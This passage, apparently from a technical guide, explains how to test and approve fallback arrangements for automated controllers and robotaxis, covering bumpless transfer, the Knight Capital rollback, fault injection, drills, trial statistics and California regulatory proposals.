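Even a well-timed return can start with a jolt, because many controllers' commands depend on past readings as well as current ones. In the simplified version of the server room, where 50 per cent cooling power holds the temperature steady, a simple cooling controller's command has two parts. The first is 5 percentage points for each degree the room is above its target. The second is a running total that rises by 1 point a minute for each degree above the target and falls at the same rate for each degree below it.

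Suppose the backup holds the room 1 °C below the target for 40 minutes. The inactive controller keeps updating its running total, which falls from 50 to 10. At the handover it commands 10 − 5 = 5 per cent cooling, and the room starts to warm by 0.45 °C a minute. The controller's only fault is that its running total reflects 40 minutes in which its commands had no effect.

The remedy, which engineers call *bumpless transfer*, is to set the running total just before the handover so that the controller's first command equals the backup's last one. Here the total should be 55, since 55 − 5 = 50. The controller then lets the room warm slowly towards its target.

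Engineers usually can't solve for a neural network's correct memory in this way. Instead, they can run the network in shadow mode for a while on current measurements and the commands that actually reached the machine, so that its memory fills with accurate information. They can then compare its proposals with the backup's commands and hand over when the two are close, or they can limit how fast the command may change, as the hotel system's clamp of ten percentage points per cycle would.

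A network without memory can still receive outdated inputs, such as an average over the last hour or a forecast from before the fault. The problem is more urgent in a car, because after five minutes the pedestrian the system was tracking has gone and another may be in front of the car. A driving system that resumes after such a gap must discard its planned path and rebuild its picture of the surroundings.

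### Removing a patch: Knight Capital

A return to normal often includes removing a patch, and the removal can do more damage than the patch did. The best-documented example is Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm whose software was hand-written rather than learned. On 1 August 2012 it sent large numbers of unintended orders for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in an order of October 2013.

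Knight had installed new code on the servers that send orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked his work. The new code reused a flag (a marker attached to some orders) that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it.

Power Peg split a customer's order into small ones and kept sending them until it had filled the total. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the program that counted the filled shares, so Power Peg no longer stopped at the total, and nobody retested it after the change.

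When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth still had only the old code, so the flag started Power Peg. Staff looked for the cause while the server kept sending orders. In one attempt to stop the orders, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. This restored the old version, so flagged orders started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight's system made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

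The rollback restored the old software, which had been safe before the update because no orders carried the flag, but now orders did carry it. Staff would have done better to stop the flagged orders or disconnect the servers from the market, then look for the cause. Before the market opened, the system had also sent 97 internal emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. These could have warned staff, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

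Operators of learned controllers can make the same mistake, and they can run into another problem if the controller retrains while a patch is in place. Suppose engineers cap the humidity readings that reach a cooling controller at 80 per cent, and the controller then retrains on several weeks of capped readings. If they remove the cap, the plant will look as it did before the patch, but the controller will receive readings of 90 per cent that are missing from its recent training data.

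After removing a patch, staff should therefore verify at least the following.

| What to verify | How to check it |
| --- | --- |
| Every machine runs the intended version | Each machine reports a fingerprint of its files, and a second person compares the list with the full inventory |
| The restored version can handle today's inputs | Engineers run recent recordings through it, including new flags, map formats and sensor types |
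| The controller has not trained on patched data | Engineers compare the training dates with the dates of the patch |
| Temporary limits are gone and permanent ones are back | A program compares current settings with a copy saved before the emergency |
| Monitors and alarms work from end to end | A test alarm travels from the sensor to the operator's screen |
| No other rule depended on the patch | The owner of each entry in the register of active rules confirms it |
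| The machine behaves as it used to | The change goes to a few machines first, with a stop signal agreed in advance |

The first check would have prevented Knight's loss. It also matters for a recall like Waymo's, where cars began returning to freeways four days before the last vehicle had its new software. That was harmless if the fleet's dispatch system allowed only updated cars onto freeways, but it is unclear from the filing whether it did.

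Staff should also lift temporary rules one at a time, so that they can tell which removal caused any new problem. With four rules in force, there are 14 combinations between all four and none, and few operators could test them all. If staff fix the order in advance, the system passes through only three of them. The order can matter a good deal. In the example of the blackout rule, the company should bring its remote assistants back to full strength before it lets the cars resume asking for confirmation at every dark signal.

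## Testing the arrangements and judging whether they suffice

Mode tables, alarms, backups and exit criteria can look sound on paper and still fail when they are needed. Whoever approves them, such as a plant's head of safety or a regulator, needs test results as well as documents.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault injection | Whether the system detects a known fault and responds as designed | How often the fault occurs, or what an unlisted fault would do |
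| Table-top exercise | Whether people and agencies agree on who decides and who acts | How long anything takes |
| Live drill | Real response times, and whether the return to normal works | What happens in an emergency much larger than the drill |

### Injecting faults into oversight channels

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break something and watch how the system responds. To test a robotaxi's remote-assistance link, they could cut it by disconnecting the modem, delay it by holding back every answer for five seconds, or overload it by flooding the assistants with requests. They could also make the link carry wrong information by showing the assistants old images with new timestamps.

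A mode table with five channels and four faults per channel gives 20 faults to inject, and 160 pairs of faults in different channels. At ten minutes a test, the single faults take under four hours and the pairs about 27, so a team with a good test bench can finish both in a week. Combinations of three channels add another 640 tests, which would take about 107 hours and are better left to an automated simulator.

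Where engineers introduce a fault determines what the test covers. Setting a software flag to "link lost" tests only the response, while unplugging the modem also tests the timer that should detect the loss. In 2003, FirstEnergy's restarted server passed a check of its processes while its alarms were still frozen. To test for that kind of failure, engineers would have to stall the alarm program and leave everything else running.

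Tests should also cover the moments when the backup has the least margin. For the server room, that is when the temperature is just below the switching threshold. If the room spends 1 per cent of its time there, only about three of 300 faults injected at random moments will occur in that state. Engineers should deliberately inject faults at these moments and report the results separately, because a large number of easy passes can hide a few serious failures.

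### Table-top exercises with outside agencies

In a table-top exercise, the people who would respond to an emergency talk through a scripted one. A facilitator gives them new information every few minutes and asks each of them what they would do. A robotaxi company should invite the fire department, the police, emergency dispatchers, the transit agency and the power company to its exercises.

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 can serve as the script for an exercise. According to SFMTA, robotaxi companies received messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. to avoid the area around a fire near Grant Avenue. Dispatchers phoned Waymo at 5:43 about a car blocking the street, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold. The facilitator could stop at each of these times and ask who at the company has seen the message and who can move the car. The script should also give the agencies a heavy workload,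 since dispatchers received about 40 per cent more emergency calls than usual that day and the fire department 58 per cent more.

Exercises like this are good at exposing conflicting assumptions. For example, the company may expect firefighters to move a blocked car, while the fire department waits for the company's crew. They don't measure delays well, because participants only say they would ring the hotline instead of ringing it. Dispatchers could test the hotline by placing ten calls at once, without warning, and checking whether the company answers each within the 30 seconds California allows.

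SFMTA notes that planners often base emergency exercises on reviews of past events, but the next emergency may be different. When Waymo cars ran out of charge in a San Francisco traffic jam on 4 July 2026, tow trucks took hours to reach them because of the jam, city officials told CBS News. A company that had rehearsed only for a blackout could easily have missed this problem. At least one exercise should therefore cover an emergency that the fleet has never faced. San Francisco gives the example of a major earthquake with gas leaks, fires and damaged evacuation routes.

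### Live drills

In a live drill, staff switch a working machine to its fallback and then return it to normal operation. This is easy in a cooling plant. Engineers can run the backup for an hour every month, which costs $50 in the earlier example.

Drills with cars are riskier, so a company should start on a closed track and then use public roads with a trained person behind the wheel. If that person has to intervene, the drill counts as a failure. After California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, the company kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Such tests can produce evidence while a restriction is in force, but they don't show how long it takes to rescue an empty car.

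Small drills also miss problems that appear only in a large fleet. In the invented blackout, about half of the 800 cars end up waiting for an answer, but a drill with eight cars would produce less than one request a minute and show nothing wrong.

A simulator can stand in for the other 792 cars, because nobody should stop hundreds of cars in city streets for practice. Each simulated car waits for an answer before it sends another request, so the assistants face a realistic load. Meanwhile, a second team looks after the cars carrying passengers.

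The return to normal needs its own tests. If every drill ends with a technician restarting the car at the depot, even 300 drills will test only the takeover. Some drills should also be unannounced and held at night, when fewer experienced people are on duty.

### How many clean trials are enough

Let p be the chance that a switch to the fallback fails. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

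(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. So 300 clean switches support the claim that the fallback fails less than 1 per cent of the time, but a claim of less than 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. A fallback that fails on average once in 200 switches has a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 without a failure.

A record with a few failures can still support the claim, but it takes more trials.

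| Failures in n trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed to support 1 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 470 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 630 |

The team has to fix the number of trials in advance and report every series it starts. A fallback that fails 1 per cent of the time will get through a series of 300 trials without a failure about once in 20 attempts. If the team can run ten such series and report only the best, it has about a 40 per cent chance of being able to present one with no failures. The count starts again after a genuine repair, but the approver should still see the series that failed.

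Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is good enough depends on how often the machine needs its fallback. A cooling plant that needs it ten times a year would have about one failure in ten years. If each of 800 cars needs it once a month, the fleet would have about 96 failures a year, and still about ten if the failure rate were 0.1 per cent.

### Why a whole fleet can fail at once

The 3/n rule assumes that one trial's result doesn't affect the chance of success in another. This is often false in a fleet, because the cars share software, maps and a network.

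Suppose all 800 cars lose their link at once, and the fallback fails 1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, about eight cars stop in a bad place, usually between 3 and 13. But if one shared cause, such as a faulty map file, decides the outcome for every car, the fallback works for all 800 cars in 99 outages out of 100 and fails for all of them in the other. Both cases average eight failures per outage, but a city able to clear eight cars in an evening couldn't clear the 800 that a shared fault would leave.

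A test of 300 cars on one afternoon can't distinguish these cases. If the map file happens to be good that day, all 300 cars pass, and the test provides little more evidence than a single trial.

Statisticians use a rough correction for trials that come in groups. If n trials come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. Ten drills with 30 cars each and a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 300/6.8 = 44 trials, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 to about 7 per cent. If the correlation is 1, only ten trials remain, and a clean record is compatible with a failure rate of about one in four.

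The correlation can't be estimated from a record with no failures, so the approver should assume a pessimistic value or count drills instead of cars. Drills on different days, in different weather and with different staff provide much more evidence than extra cars on the same afternoon.

Engineers should also look for shared causes of failure by listing everything that the cars, their fallback and the recovery crews depend on. The December power cut, for example, hit both the traffic signals and Waymo's own facilities. Such a list is more likely to reveal these links than switching to the fallback another thousand times on a normal day.

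### Measures to record

The operator should record the same measures in drills and real emergencies, so that the approver can compare them.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to detect | From the start of the fault to the change of mode | Starting the clock at the first alarm leaves out the time when nobody knew |
| Time to a safe state | From the start of the fault until the last affected machine is safe | An average hides the worst cases |
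| Share of rules past expiry | Rules still in force after their deadline without a valid renewal, divided by all rules that reached their deadline | Routine renewals can keep it at zero |
| Share of patches reversed on time | Temporary patches removed from every machine by the due date, divided by all those due for removal | Staff may count a patch as removed when one machine still has it |

The measured delay can vary widely depending on when the clock starts. At 5:53 p.m. on the day of the Grant Avenue fire, 21 minutes had passed since the first message to avoid the area, but only ten since the phone call about the blocked street. A company that starts timing when an agent picks up would have recorded no delay while the dispatcher was on hold.

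Averages can be just as misleading. If 19 drills each take ten seconds to reach a safe state and the twentieth takes ten minutes, the average is about 40 seconds. The approver needs to see the slowest result and the reason for it.

Some of this information already exists for robotaxis but is not public. The California Public Utilities Commission's 2024 *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* requires companies to report the kind of two-minute stops that Waymo counted after the power cut. Waymo objects that only an expert review of each stop can show whether the car really needed outside help. That is a good reason not to treat every stop as a failure, but a stopped car can block an ambulance whatever the cause. San Francisco cannot see the times and locations in Waymo's detailed reports because the company claims they are confidential.

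From July 2028, the state law on system-wide failures will also require companies to report how quickly they respond to incidents involving their vehicles, according to Engadget.

### What authorities ask for

In February 2026 San Francisco asked the CPUC to work with the state's motor vehicle department on new requirements. SFMTA's filing proposes that robotaxi companies should have to:

- write emergency plans that suit the size of their fleets and draw on their performance in real emergencies
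- consult the affected public agencies about drafts
- give local authorities the number, duration and location of stoppages on request
- test the plans with agencies in table-top exercises and, on request, on the road
- update the plans when the fleet or service area grows

These requests are sensible, and the last is particularly important because a remote-assistance desk that copes with 400 cars may fail badly with 800. But the list has no pass mark, so a company could take part in an exercise, do badly and still comply. Setting a maximum time for clearing a blocked street would help.

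Waymo, which had told the commission that the power cut raised no issue for this rulemaking, pointed to improvements it had already made, a round-the-clock team of incident managers and more than 100 experts on call. KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026) reports that Waymo later told the council it had trained nearly 300 local first responders. These measures may help, but staff numbers and training don't show how quickly the company can clear a street.

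Waymo also opposed having to submit a new attestation whenever a change to its operational design domain materially affects its passenger safety plan. It argued that the requirement was meant to give newcomers on-road experience, which established companies already have. That argument is reasonable for driving, but experience with a smaller fleet is much weaker evidence that the remote assistants can handle a larger one.

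The commission has so far moved slowly on San Francisco's request. CPUC (2025) opened the proceeding on 28 August 2025, and a commissioner set its scope on 14 April 2026. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated 4 September, covers exemptions, the reinstatement of permits, changes to operational design domains, airports and purpose-built vehicles. It does not cover emergency planning, which San Francisco had asked the commission to address early. The commission could vote on the proposal on 8 October at the earliest, and the proposal has no legal effect unless the commission approves it. The proceeding will stay open either way.

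Waymo got permission in August to expand in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026). San Francisco says companies cooperate best with local agencies while a permit decision is pending, so a regulator that wants a tested emergency plan should ask for it before approving an expansion.

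Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that California's motor vehicle department now requires companies to make yearly updates to their plans for dealing with first responders. A state law that takes effect in 2028 will require "local incident technicians" who can help at the scene. Companies previously had no duty to provide such help, according to Conklin (2026) in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, written for an organisation of cities that supported the bill. An exercise should still test whether the technicians can get through a traffic jam.

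For industrial plants, the main guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and other partner agencies published it in December 2025. Operational technology means the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes, such as those in a cooling plant. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, train their staff and check that using AI in the plant is justified. They also call for clear governance with continuing tests of the models, and for human oversight, failsafes and incident response plans that cover the AI system.

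This advice covers only principles, so an operator still has to decide how quickly the backup must take over and how many drills are enough. The approver should ask for those figures in writing before the tests begin.

### Grounds for refusing approval

A "no" to any of these questions would justify refusing approval:

- Have engineers disabled the real oversight channels, as well as simulating their loss in software?
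- Can the fallback work without the channel whose loss triggers it?
- Do the drills support the claimed failure rate if cars tested on the same day don't count as independent trials?
- Has the company tested its remote assistants and recovery plans for the full number of machines in service?
- Have emergency dispatchers called the hotline without warning and got through in time?
- Have staff practised the whole return to normal, including the removal of temporary rules and patches?
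- Does someone with no stake in resuming service judge the results?
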